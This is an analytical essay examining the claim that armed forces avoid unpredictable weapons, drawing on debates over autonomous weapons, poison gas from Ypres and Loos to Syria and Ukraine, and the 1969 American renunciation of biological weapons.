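# Predictability as a military constraint, from poison gas to autonomous weapons

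## The claim that armed forces prefer predictable weapons

A weapon's predictability is how well its users can foresee what it will do and what effects it will have. Writers on arms control often argue that armed forces shun weapons whose effects they cannot foresee or control, and that this helps explain why most states gave up poison gas and biological weapons. The same argument now appears in the debate over autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States discuss these systems in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where they decide by consensus. Some participants want a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, while opponents of a ban answer that armed forces have their own reasons not to field them.

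About 40 armed forces have deployed simple autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, Michael Horowitz told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Horowitz, an American political scientist, oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote United States policy on autonomous weapons. One simple type is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that the crew can switch to automatic fire when too many missiles arrive at once. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, also counts landmines as autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces have mostly limited the other types to use against missiles, radars or warships, in places without civilians and with an operator who can intervene. Those limits are now loosening. The argument about predictability is mainly about weapons that may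 follow, such as those that roam over a wide area, work in swarms or run on software trained on data.

### The argument and its proponents

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Commanders plan around the effects of their weapons, so they need to foresee those effects.
2. A weapon with unforeseeable effects endangers the force that uses it.
3. Armed forces gave up such weapons in the past, gas and germs above all, because of that danger.
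4. Unpredictable autonomous weapons are like gas and germs in this respect.
5. Armed forces will therefore avoid unpredictable autonomous weapons too.

Horowitz has returned to the first two premises and the conclusion for a decade. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, reported the view that armed forces are unlikely to deploy "inherently unpredictable weapons" that would accomplish missions less well than their existing weapons. He endorsed this view outright for missiles and other munitions, arguing that armed forces would adopt autonomous versions only if these were demonstrably better, "precisely for reasons of controllability". Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applied the same reasoning to nuclear early warning, arguing that systems with large safety flaws do not work well and that "militaries want their systems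 to work". In the interview with Schneider, he added that commanders and operators also have a personal motive, because their lives may depend on how a weapon performs.

Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army major, made a similar case in 2018 in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer*. She thought the legal objection to unpredictable lethal machines was compelling, and that the tactical objection, a matter of "common sense alone", was even stronger.

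Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, warned in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016) of "high-tempo fratricide", the rapid killing of friendly forces by mistake. If a person must approve each attack, a faulty weapon makes one error and then waits. Without that pause, it can repeat the error faster than anyone can intervene. Sauer concluded that armed forces have an incentive to keep humans in the chain of decision as a fail-safe. This is a more modest claim than step 5, because a force can keep the weapon and run it with a person in the chain.

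These writers agree about the incentive but draw opposite conclusions about policy. McKendrick took it as one reason a ban is unnecessary. Sauer listed it alongside legal, political and ethical objections and still called for a ban, so he evidently did not expect self-interest to be enough. Horowitz was not much worried about an American drone swarm going rogue, but allowed that some other armed forces might give more cause for concern.

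Taylor Jones of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, objects in *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* (2020) that competition rewards unpredictability, because when two such weapons meet, the one whose moves the enemy can predict will lose. Part of this objection relies on an ambiguity about who is doing the predicting. A missile that weaves at random is unpredictable to the gunner trying to shoot it down, but the crew that launched it still knows where it is meant to land. Commanders need to be able to predict their own weapons and are glad to keep the enemy from doing so. The objection does hold where a weapon gains its edge by adapting in ways its own crew could not have anticipated, because the same behavior then surprises both the enemy and the user.

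The conclusion does not strictly follow from the premises, because armed forces can avoid only the weapons they believe to be unpredictable. *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that if armed forces judge machines competent enough to replace humans in battlefield decisions, the machines will probably be at least as good as humans at avoiding errors. The essay does not consider that this judgment could be wrong. Horowitz describes a recurrent early phase of a technology when users overestimate its effectiveness and stop looking for its mistakes. A force in that phase could field an unpredictable weapon while believing it to be predictable.

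### Four kinds of unpredictability

People who call a weapon unpredictable may have any of four faults in mind, and the faults do not harm the same people.

A weapon may fail to work, like a shell that does not explode. Its reliability is the share of uses in which it does what its makers designed it to do. Poor reliability is often the easiest fault to plan around. A gunner who knows that one shell in twenty is a dud can fire a few more and predict the result of the whole barrage fairly well, without knowing which shells will fail.

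A weapon's physical effects may spread beyond the target the user chose, even when the weapon works. Gas drifts on the wind, and an infection passes from person to person. The harm may even reach the user's own forces, territory or population, which is called blowback.

An autonomous weapon attacks when its sensors register something that fits a stored profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, so its user does not know in advance exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. The user may still know the rule it follows. The Israeli Harpy, a missile that circles until it detects a certain kind of radar, will destroy the radar whether it stands on a military base or on a school. Horowitz nevertheless declined to call the Harpy inherently unpredictable, because its rule is simple and the person who launches it knows that rule. With software trained on data, the user may not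 know the rule either. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications (2025)* lists misclassification under unfamiliar conditions among the risks of such weapons. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of vehicles in forests might make errors in a desert, possibly without anyone having discovered the problem beforehand.

Finally, the user may lose control after release. Controllability is the ability to limit, redirect, recall or stop a weapon once it is on its way. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, divided control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do in a given setting and the ability to correct it when it does something else. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the first American policy on these weapons, measured the danger by the damage a system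 could do before anyone could correct it. By that measure, the inability to recall an artillery shell matters little, because the shell lands within a minute or so and roughly where the crew aimed it. A fault has far more time to do harm in a weapon that searches for targets for hours over a wide area. Remote switches help only while the radio link holds, as *Defense One's Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out, and only if the faulty system still responds to commands.

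A weapon's predictability depends partly on how and where it is used. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* says that all autonomous systems are unpredictable to a degree, because their surroundings trigger them, but that limiting the task, the period and the area of use makes the consequences easier to foresee. A weapon that attacks anything shaped like a warship is fairly predictable in an empty stretch of ocean and much less so near a busy port.

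This matters for premise 4. Gas and germs are unpredictable mainly in how far their effects spread, and autonomous weapons mainly in which targets they select. In both cases the user cannot say beforehand who will suffer, but the available remedies differ. A commander can confine an autonomous weapon to a patch of sea for twenty minutes but cannot control where the wind carries gas or germs. A Hoover Institution essay that draws lessons for military AI from chemical weapons warns that the two are far from technically comparable. The analogy is therefore strongest for autonomous weapons whose users cannot or will not limit them in area and time.

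### Indiscriminate attacks and the need for foresight

The law of war has its own requirement of foresight, and it exists to protect civilians. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Its fourth paragraph covers three cases:

- the attacker does not direct the attack at a specific military objective;
- the attacker uses a weapon or method that nobody can direct at a specific military objective;
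- the attacker uses a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.

In each case the attack is of a nature to strike military targets and civilians without distinction. The conference that drew up the Protocol adopted the article by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it, arguing that the paragraph's complexity would seriously hamper defence against an invader. According to the ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, the definition has since become customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty and also applies in civil wars.

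The third case is the least settled. The ICRC concedes that this case "begs the question" of what the limits are, and answers that state practice points to weapons whose effects cannot be controlled in time and space. A United States Air Force pamphlet gives the example of biological weapons, which a force might aim at a military target but whose effects it cannot control after launch.

An attack can be indiscriminate even if the weapon is not. A soldier who fires an accurate rifle blindly into a village makes an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC's *Indiscriminate attacks* includes the example of an air force that treats several separate military targets in a city as a single target and bombs the whole area. A weapon is itself indiscriminate if users cannot aim it at a military target, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires, even in the circumstances its makers intended it for.

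The law depends on foresight because it governs decisions, and an attacker decides before the effects occur. Directing a weapon at a target requires grounds for expecting the weapon to hit it. The companion rule on proportionality prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A commander who cannot form an expectation cannot make that comparison, and a lucky outcome does not excuse the failure to make it.

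Autonomous weapons are hard to fit into this scheme because the last human decision may come well before the strike. The ICRC holds that when users activate a weapon, they must judge whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. If users cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, the ICRC regards its use as "tantamount to blind firing". It concludes that weapons that go on learning after launch, and some complex swarms, would probably be indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC is pressing for a new treaty, and not all states share its position. McKendrick opposed a ban, but in 2018 she took a position close to the ICRC's, writing that existing law already effectively prohibits machines that would have to make such judgements themselves.

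Outsiders can seldom check what an attacker foresaw. Townley observes in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards* that civil society groups and the United Nations often lack access to targeting data, and therefore judge attacks by their effects or declare a weapon unlawful in itself. Historians face a similar difficulty when they try to establish why an armed force did not use a weapon it had.

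### A decision rule

The legal rule and premise 2 both favour foresight, but they count different victims. Premise 2 counts harm to the user. A weapon that spares the user and scatters its harm among foreign civilians violates the law without giving its owner any selfish reason to stop. A simple rule shows how much turns on this. Let the value of using a weapon be

*V* = *pB* − *qH* − *wrC*

where *p* is the chance of the intended benefit *B*, *q* the chance of blowback that costs *H*, *r* the chance of civilian harm *C*, and *w* the weight that the user gives to that harm. The user rejects the weapon when *V* falls below the value of the best alternative. The comparison follows advice that Scharre takes from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents: weigh the catastrophic potential of a system against the cost of the alternative. For this purpose fratricide counts as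 blowback.

The numbers in this example are invented. An armed force is considering an autonomous swarm that has a 0.7 chance of success, which is worth 100. There is a 0.3 chance that the swarm attacks the force's own troops, a loss of 100, and a 0.2 chance that it attacks civilians, a harm of 100 to which the force gives a weight of 0.2. The swarm is therefore worth 70 − 30 − 4 = 36 to the force. Its remotely piloted drones succeed half the time, have a 0.05 chance of hitting friendly troops, and harm no civilians. They are worth 50 − 5 = 45, so the force keeps them, as the argument predicts.

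| Situation | *pB* | *qH* | *wrC* | Value of swarm | Value of drones | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 70 | 30 | 4 | 36 | 45 | Drones |
| Enemy jams the drones' radio links | 70 | 30 | 4 | 36 | 15 | Swarm |
| Harm falls mostly on civilians | 70 | 5 | 9 | 56 | 45 | Swarm |
| Harm falls mostly on civilians, and *w* = 1 | 70 | 5 | 45 | 20 | 45 | Drones |

In the second row the enemy has learned to jam the drones, so their chance of success drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The force now uses the swarm, although it is as unpredictable as before. In the third row the drones work again, but the force plans to release the swarm over enemy cities, far from its own troops. The chance of blowback falls to 0.05 and the chance of civilian harm rises to 0.45. The total risk is the same, but civilians now bear more of it, and the force again chooses the swarm. A force that gave civilian harm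 full weight would value the swarm at 20 in both places and would not use it in either.

Proponents have noticed, but discuss only briefly, that the argument depends on what other weapons are available. Horowitz remarks in an endnote that armed forces are especially unlikely to deploy unpredictable weapons given that remotely piloted ones exist. Remotely piloted weapons are a weaker alternative when their communications are jammed or an enemy acts faster than a human operator can respond. A state's position also matters. Scharre thought that military underdogs, or states whose survival is at stake, might logically accept greater operational risks. Horowitz similarly predicts that the states least confident they could retaliate after a nuclear first strike are the most likely to use AI in their nuclear forces in dangerous ways.

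The rule also treats *p*, *q* and *r* as known, but with an unpredictable weapon they are uncertain. Scharre recalls Richard Feynman's finding, after the shuttle *Challenger* broke up, that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. Even a correct figure can mislead, because a risk that seems small adds up over many encounters. If the chance of fratricide is 1 in 10,000, a million encounters with friendly forces would produce about a hundred incidents. A cautious force might respond to this uncertainty by assuming the worst about *q*, while an enthusiastic one might take good test results as proof that *q* is close to zero.

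### Rival explanations of restraint

Restraint is a decision not to acquire, field or use a weapon that is technically available. Premise 3 attributes past restraint to unpredictability, and it has at least four competitors:

- Fear of retaliation: a state holds a weapon back because its enemy could answer in kind.
- Moral norm: people come to regard a weapon as shameful, and Jones credits this stigma, more than the legal force of the bans, with preventing large-scale use of chemical and biological weapons.
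- Military culture: officers neglect weapons that do not fit the way their service has learned to fight.
- Low utility: armed forces part easily with weapons that add little to their chances of success, which agrees with the finding of the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, in a summary by the think tank CNAS (2022), that countries tend to resist bans on weapons of proven usefulness.

These explanations are hard to separate because unpredictability can make a weapon both less useful and more repellent. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence (2023)* explains success in arms control partly by weighing a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, and it counts indiscriminateness as part of that horribleness. The argument from predictability holds only if indiscriminateness also lowers military value. The choice of explanation matters for autonomous weapons. If armed forces gave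 up gas because it was of little use, the precedent gives no reason to expect them to give up an autonomous weapon that is somewhat erratic but very useful. If they gave it up out of shame, much depends on whether people come to feel the same about machines that select human targets.

The evidence comes from cases ranging from the gas clouds of 1915 and the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 to the drones now flying over Ukraine. The same questions apply to each. What could the users not foresee: whether the weapon would work, how far its effects would spread, what it would strike, or whether they could stop it? Who would have been harmed? What else could the force have used to do the same job? Did restraint hold, even when that alternative was failing?

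## Poison gas from 1915 to the present

Poison gas is one of the two main precedents for the predictability argument. In its first form it was extremely hard to control, and armies used more of it as they learned to control it better. In the Second World War, when they could control it better still, the armies fighting in Europe did not use it in battle. Any explanation of their restraint also has to account for the earlier increase in use.

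### Cloud gas and the wind

The German army began large-scale gas warfare on 22 April 1915 near the Belgian town of Ypres. Soldiers dug steel cylinders of liquid chlorine into the front trench, ran pipes over the parapet and opened the valves. The liquid boiled off into a greenish-yellow cloud, which the wind carried towards the enemy. Chlorine is about two and a half times as heavy as air, so the cloud stayed close to the ground and sank into the opposing trenches, where it damaged men's lungs, causing them to fill with fluid.

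The wind alone carried the gas to the enemy, so it had to blow towards them, steadily and fairly gently. In calm air, the cloud hung over the men who had released it. A strong wind broke it up, and on sunny days rising warm air lifted it over the enemy's heads. Once the valves were open, nobody could redirect the gas or call it back. The users' only safeguard was to wait for a suitable wind, as German troops did for days at Ypres. An army attacking to a timetable had less freedom to wait.

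### The British attack at Loos

On 25 September 1915 the British army used gas for the first time, at Loos, a mining town in northern France. Britain had condemned the German use of gas earlier in the war, as the National Army Museum notes, but its commanders were looking for a way to break through. Sir Douglas Haig, who commanded the attacking army, thought he had too little artillery and, according to Patrick in *Scotland's regiments suffered heavily in the great advance*, used gas and smoke to make up for the shortage. The battle also supported larger French offensives, so the British could not put it off until the wind was right.

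*The Battle of Loos, 1915* describes a British plan to release 140 tons of chlorine from 5,100 cylinders, meant to overwhelm the crude masks German soldiers then had. Crews opened the valves at about 5:50 a.m., and the infantry advanced forty minutes later. In places the wind blew the gas back into the British trenches. Elsewhere the gas barely moved, and *World War I Battle Of Loos* describes large clouds lingering between the lines as the infantry walked forward in poor masks. The gas injured 2,632 British soldiers, seven of whom died. Mental Floss' *Disaster At Loos* gives somewhat different figures: 5,500 cylinders, more than 150 tons, and 2,200 casualties on the British left before the attack began.

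Blowback at Loos was common but mostly mild. The British army's own gas caused about 4 per cent of its 59,247 casualties in the battle and a tiny share of the deaths. In the decision rule, *q* was high, *H* was low, and the alternative was to send infantry forward with too few guns. The British kept using gas after Loos and looked for better ways to deliver it. In April 1916 at Hulluch, a mile to the north, the wind blew one of the German army's gas clouds back towards its own troops. The Germans suffered roughly 1,500 gas casualties there and also kept using gas.

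### Shells, mustard gas and masks

During 1916, artillery shells began to replace cylinders. A shell holds far less gas, but it bursts roughly where the gunner aims it, so the wind matters much less. Gunners could also reach targets miles behind the front and fire in weather that would have ruined a cloud attack. By the usual estimates, armies used more than 100,000 tons of gas in the war, most of it in 1917 and 1918. Mattox writes in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* that both sides first endured gas and finally embraced it, though they found it distasteful.

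Masks improved over the same period. A soldier with a good mask could survive chlorine, so chemists looked for agents that a mask alone would not stop. Mustard gas, which the German army introduced in July 1917, is an oily liquid that blisters the skin through clothing. It evaporates slowly and can poison the ground for days or even weeks. Gunners could predict this effect fairly well, but it meant that the army that fired the gas could not safely occupy the ground soon afterwards either. The usual estimate for the whole war is about 1.3 million gas casualties, of whom some 90,000 died.

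This history supports the first premise of the predictability argument, since armies used more gas once they could better predict where it would go. It is a problem for the third premise, which says that armies later held back because gas was unpredictable, because gas had become much less unpredictable by then.

### The treaties and the reasons for them

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, before anyone had made a gas shell, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. Price and Tannenwald report in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not think it mattered much. The declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves. It covered only projectiles, so the chlorine released from cylinders in 1915 arguably fell outside it.

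After the First World War, chemical companies and the armies' own gas services in the United States and Britain exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. The companies wanted tariffs and the gas services wanted to survive. According to Price and Tannenwald, the campaign backfired because it alarmed the public and led to new efforts to ban gas. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised that states should treat gas like any other weapon and forbid its use only against cities and other large bodies of noncombatants. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a ban on all first use instead. The other delegates agreed because they saw it as a restatement of earlier bans and knew that it would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare.

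The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Protocol prohibits using poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war, but not making or storing them. Many states reserved the right to reply in kind, so in practice the Protocol banned only first use. The United States later separated bacteriological weapons from gas in its own policy.

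The Protocol's preamble justifies the ban on the ground that the opinion of the civilised world had justly condemned gas. Germany had already disputed that view in 1915, arguing that gas was no crueller than shattering men with artillery. In the US Senate, David Reed objected that the Protocol would make American troops blow up or bayonet enemies whom gas would only have blinded for an hour or so. The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

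The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes much further. Its members, now 193 states, may not develop, produce, store or use chemical weapons. They must destroy any they have, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verify the destruction. They also may not use tear gas and other riot control agents as a method of warfare, although their police may use them. Price and Tannenwald note that the states that opposed the Convention, many of them Arab, objected to giving up chemical weapons while Israel kept a nuclear arsenal, but did not defend the use of gas.

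Neither the Protocol nor the Convention gives danger to the user as a reason for the ban. The experts at Washington came closer to the predictability argument than either text, but they were concerned about people in cities. A treaty may not state all the reasons behind it, though, and a government can give up a weapon more easily if its generals never liked it.

### Why armies in Europe did not use gas in the Second World War

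Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan used it in China, and Nazi Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps. But armies that had prepared for gas warfare and expected it did not use gas on European battlefields in 1939–45, apart from a few isolated incidents.

The most familiar explanation is deterrence. Britain and Germany exchanged promises not to use gas first, and each warned that it would reply in kind. In 1942, when Stalin feared a German gas attack, Churchill promised that the Allies would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on the Soviet Union. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro 2000) finds that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. Germany also neglected gas because its early conventional attacks succeeded, raw materials ran short, and many of its newest agents were not ready for delivery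 when the war began. Deterrence has little to do with the unpredictability of weapons, since a state that fears retaliation holds back because it can foresee the enemy's reply.

Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, also political scientists, think deterrence does not fully explain why states refrained from using gas. Fear of retaliation did not stop the same governments from bombing cities or sinking merchant ships. Nor can it explain why states held back when the enemy had no gas to use in return, as in the Korean War or the French war in Algeria. Price and Tannenwald attribute this restraint to a taboo. Decades of diplomacy had marked gas as a weapon that a civilised state might not use, and this stigma kept armed forces from making it a standard part of their arsenals. They deny that the taboo simply follows from the physical properties of gas, and point out that gas was the easiest of the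 new offensive weapons of the time to defend against.

The taboo against poison gas protected some people better than others. Italy defended its conduct in Ethiopia by saying that the Ethiopians were not a civilised nation. Shame probably did not restrain Hitler or Stalin either, though it may have indirectly left their armies less ready for gas warfare.

*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) compares gas with bombing and submarine warfare, which governments had also denounced between the wars. All three produced accidents or unintended attacks. Bombing and submarine warfare escalated, while gas warfare did not, even though both sides had several chances to treat an incident as an excuse to escalate. Legro attributes the difference to organisational culture, meaning an armed force's beliefs about the best way to fight.

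| Place and date | Incident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Jasło, Poland, September 1939 | Polish troops defending a bridge used mustard gas, killing or injuring several Germans | German commanders assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder blocked its use as propaganda |
| Eastern front, summer 1941 | German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds | German leaders conceded that one gas bomb might have fallen and otherwise ignored the reports |
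| Bari, Italy, December 1943 | German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs, and the gas spread over the harbour and town | The Allies censored medical reports and tried to keep the release secret |
| Anzio, Italy | A German shell hit an Allied chemical depot, and gas drifted towards the German lines | The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him |
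| Central Germany, April 1945 | An accident at a depot contaminated the surrounding twenty kilometres | The German military proposed telling the Allies where its stocks were, but Hitler refused |

Officers on both sides disliked gas for practical and social reasons. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came to the front to work with it and the privileges of the special gas companies. German doctrine called for fast armoured advances, and gas munitions would have clogged the supply lines. Gas attacks would also have required central control, but the German army left many decisions to junior commanders.

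Unpredictability plays a part in Legro's account. The British army had no single war scenario to plan for, and this held back gas, whose effects depended on local weather and terrain. In 1944 the British chiefs of staff did not want bombers to carry gas in place of high explosives and incendiaries, because they considered the existing bombs well tried and known to work. Their reasoning is close to the first premise of the predictability argument. But Legro adds that the bombing offensive was not working as intended and that air force culture kept the chiefs from seeing this. They may have thought the existing bombs were predictable only because they were familiar.

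Some of Legro's evidence fits deterrence just as well. Halder seems to have kept the Polish incident quiet because he feared that publicity might set off a gas war. In 1942 the British army preferred to ignore Japanese gas attacks in China because India was vulnerable to similar attacks. But in 1944, when India was no longer at risk, the chiefs of staff still would not accept the evidence of Japanese use, which culture explains better than fear does.

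The military historian Bret Devereaux (2020), in *Collections: Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, gives the simpler explanation that gas is not much use to a modern army. Armies that survive by concealment and win by moving fast gain little from a weapon that poisons the ground ahead of them. Protection is also cheap. Devereaux puts an American gas mask at about $270 and a protective suit at a little less, while no armour a soldier can carry will stop a one-ton bomb. To cause mass casualties in battle, an army would need tons of even a very lethal agent, and he thinks the same weight of high explosive would be more effective. He finds it hard to imagine that Stalin would have held back a weapon he thought would win the war when German troops were close to Moscow.

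Devereaux finds further support in later events. The United States and Russia refused to join the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, but both agreed to destroy their chemical weapons, and the United States finished doing so in 2023. This is what one would expect if governments give up weapons they no longer need. Devereaux's test is whether gas does better than the explosives it would replace, much as the decision rule compares a weapon with its best alternative. Unpredictability matters little here, because a commander who fires mustard gas knows that it will get in the way of his own advance.

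Legro reports that all the participants in the Second World War credited gas with significant military value, and after trials in December 1939 the British described it as potentially a weapon "of great value". Price and Tannenwald's best counterexample to the view that gas was useless comes from the Pacific, where American troops fought Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels. In their view gas would have been enormously effective there, and Japan could not have threatened to reply in kind. American troops used flamethrowers instead. The example also weakens the case that unpredictability was the main reason for restraint, because wind matters much less in a cave than in an open field.

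The European case cannot settle the dispute, because the four explanations mostly predict the same outcome there. According to Price and Tannenwald, historians of the war largely agree that gas went unused because of a mixture of mutual threats, abhorrence and poor preparation. Unpredictability contributed somewhat to the poor preparation and may have helped persuade commanders that gas was more trouble than it was worth, but it is not the main reason in any of the four explanations.

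### Iraq and Syria

If Devereaux is right, gas should reappear where weak armies fight static wars against people without masks. The largest uses since 1945 fit that description. In its war with Iran (1980–88), Iraq turned to gas after its attempts at a war of manoeuvre failed. It used gas first to stop massed Iranian infantry and later to clear the way for its own attacks. Some Iranian units did not even have enough rifles. The gas injured or killed tens of thousands of Iranians by the usual estimates, and in March 1988 it killed several thousand people in Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq.

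Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran. Price and Tannenwald point out that even then, its leaders said they supported the general prohibition and claimed a right to defend their territory. The two scholars see this as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger since 1915, when Germany openly argued that gas was no worse than shells. The taboo may have grown stronger in what governments say in public, but it did not protect the people Iraq attacked.

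In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's government used chlorine and the nerve agent sarin in a civil war that consisted largely of sieges. The deadliest attack came on 21 August 2013 in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Asharq Al-Awsat's *The OPCW praises Damascus's role in disposing of the legacy of Assad's programme* (2026) reports that at least ten rockets killed more than 1,400 civilians. Devereaux attributes the use of gas to the weakness of Assad's forces, which lacked modern guided weapons and were dropping barrels filled with explosives and scrap metal. Engelsberg Ideas' *Chemical weapons and war* credits the attack with stopping a rebel advance when Assad was close to defeat. In either case, the harm fell mainly on people whose lives the government did not value, which means a low *w* in the decision rule.

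Soon after the attack, Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or not taboo* that it had reinforced the taboo on chemical weapons, because both sides denied responsibility and much of the world reacted with outrage. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors later confirmed that all the declared agents had been destroyed, but the declaration was incomplete, and chemical attacks continued. By January 2026, OPCW investigators had named the perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

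Since Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors have reached places that were closed to them before. The OPCW (2026) reported visits to eight undeclared sites in November 2025 and January 2026. At one of them, a sample from an earlier visit had tested positive for a chemical warfare agent. In May 2026 the organisation disclosed a much larger find. *Syria's mission to the OPCW*, from the state news agency SANA, lists 54 aerial bombs like those that Assad's forces used at Latamneh in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those that struck Ghouta. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) describes the find as a security threat if other remaining stocks fall into the wrong hands. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs. Defence24 reports that 19 of the 26 problems with Syria's original declaration are still unresolved.

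### Tear gas in Ukraine

Much of the front in Ukraine has become static, with soldiers sheltering in trenches and cellars. Ukraine accuses Russia of using tear gas to drive them out. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW in March that Russian drones had dropped grenades filled with the riot control agents CS and CN. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use...* cites Western intelligence findings that Russian forces then fire on the soldiers who come out. Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine* reports that the American and British governments have also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War.

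Ukraine's count of incidents has risen from more than 4,600 by October 2024 to more than 12,500 by March 2026, according to Ukraine's (2026) reply to Russia, and to 14,000 by November. Soldiers went for medical care after about 3,000 of these incidents. The totals are Ukraine's own, and the OPCW has tested samples from only a few places. Its laboratories confirmed CS on three occasions between November 2024 and June 2025. The report on the last of these blamed neither side, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples* (2025).

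In November 2026 a Ukrainian investigation with OPCW assistance connected the gas to the Russian military for the first time. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that the investigation concerned a single attack in September 2024, for which investigators had a video of a drone dropping a grenade onto Ukrainian troops. According to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results...*, the investigation also traced such grenades from a Russian state factory through a military arsenal to units at the front. If that is right, the grenades are part of normal military supply and were not improvised by a few units. On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. Russia has denied using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them.

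Russia's use of tear gas in Ukraine shows how much the method of delivery can matter. At Loos, British soldiers released 140 tons of chlorine from their own trench and depended on the wind to carry it to the enemy. A drone operator in Ukraine can watch a trench on a screen and drop a single grenade into it from a safe distance. If the wind carries the gas away, the operator has lost only one grenade and can send another. Tear gas seldom kills, however, so its use does not show that Russia would use sarin or mustard gas as freely.

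## Biological weapons and the American renunciation of 1969

In November 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or other microbes to spread disease. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, said that germ warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. This is the most cited case for the claim that armed forces avoid unpredictable weapons, because the president of a country that already owned such weapons gave unpredictability as his reason for renouncing them. Most of the papers behind the decision are now public and show what officials told each other in private.

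### Germ weapons before 1969

As far as historians know, only Japan used biological weapons on a large scale in the twentieth century. Jonathan Tucker's *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000) recounts how the army physician Shiro Ishii tried to make the effects of disease more predictable and controllable. Ishii ran Unit 731, a secret unit in occupied Manchuria that tested germs on prisoners. In 1940 Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese towns and started outbreaks. Two years later Japanese troops overran an area that their own side had contaminated. A Japanese prisoner told American interrogators that more than 10,000 of these soldiers fell ill and over 1,700 died, mostly of cholera. If the prisoner was right, Japan did far more harm to its own troops than the British had done to theirs with gas at Loos, yet it kept the unit going until 1945.

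In the spring of 1944, when neither Britain nor the United States had an atomic bomb, Winston Churchill asked the Americans for 500,000 anthrax bombs to use if Hitler attacked Britain with germs. British tests had already made the Scottish island of Gruinard too dangerous to enter, and it remained so until 1990, because anthrax spores can survive in soil for decades. The Americans nevertheless built a huge plant in Indiana, which was still preparing for production when the war ended.

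By the late 1960s the American stockpile included two lethal bacteria, those that cause anthrax and tularaemia, and three microbes meant to make people ill but usually not kill them. It also included two toxins, poisons that living things produce. The army kept the filled munitions in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas.

### What the field trials could predict

The American armed forces tested germ warfare on a large scale in the 1950s and 1960s. They mostly used simulants, which are microbes or powders that they believed harmless and that drift through the air much as real agents do. In 1950 a navy ship sprayed bacteria off San Francisco, and the army calculated that nearly all of the city's 800,000 people had breathed them in. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) mentions later tests in which men dropped light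 bulbs full of simulant in the New York subway or sprayed it from briefcases at Washington's National Airport.

In the Shady Grove trials, held at night in the Pacific in 1964, a jet sprayed infectious bacteria upwind of five tugboats carrying caged monkeys. The largest cloud was 32 miles long and travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. Tucker takes this as proof that an attacker could have reached an entire city's population. He calls Nixon's stated reasons "demonstrably false", because the agents had behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions and none of those in the stockpile spread from person to person.

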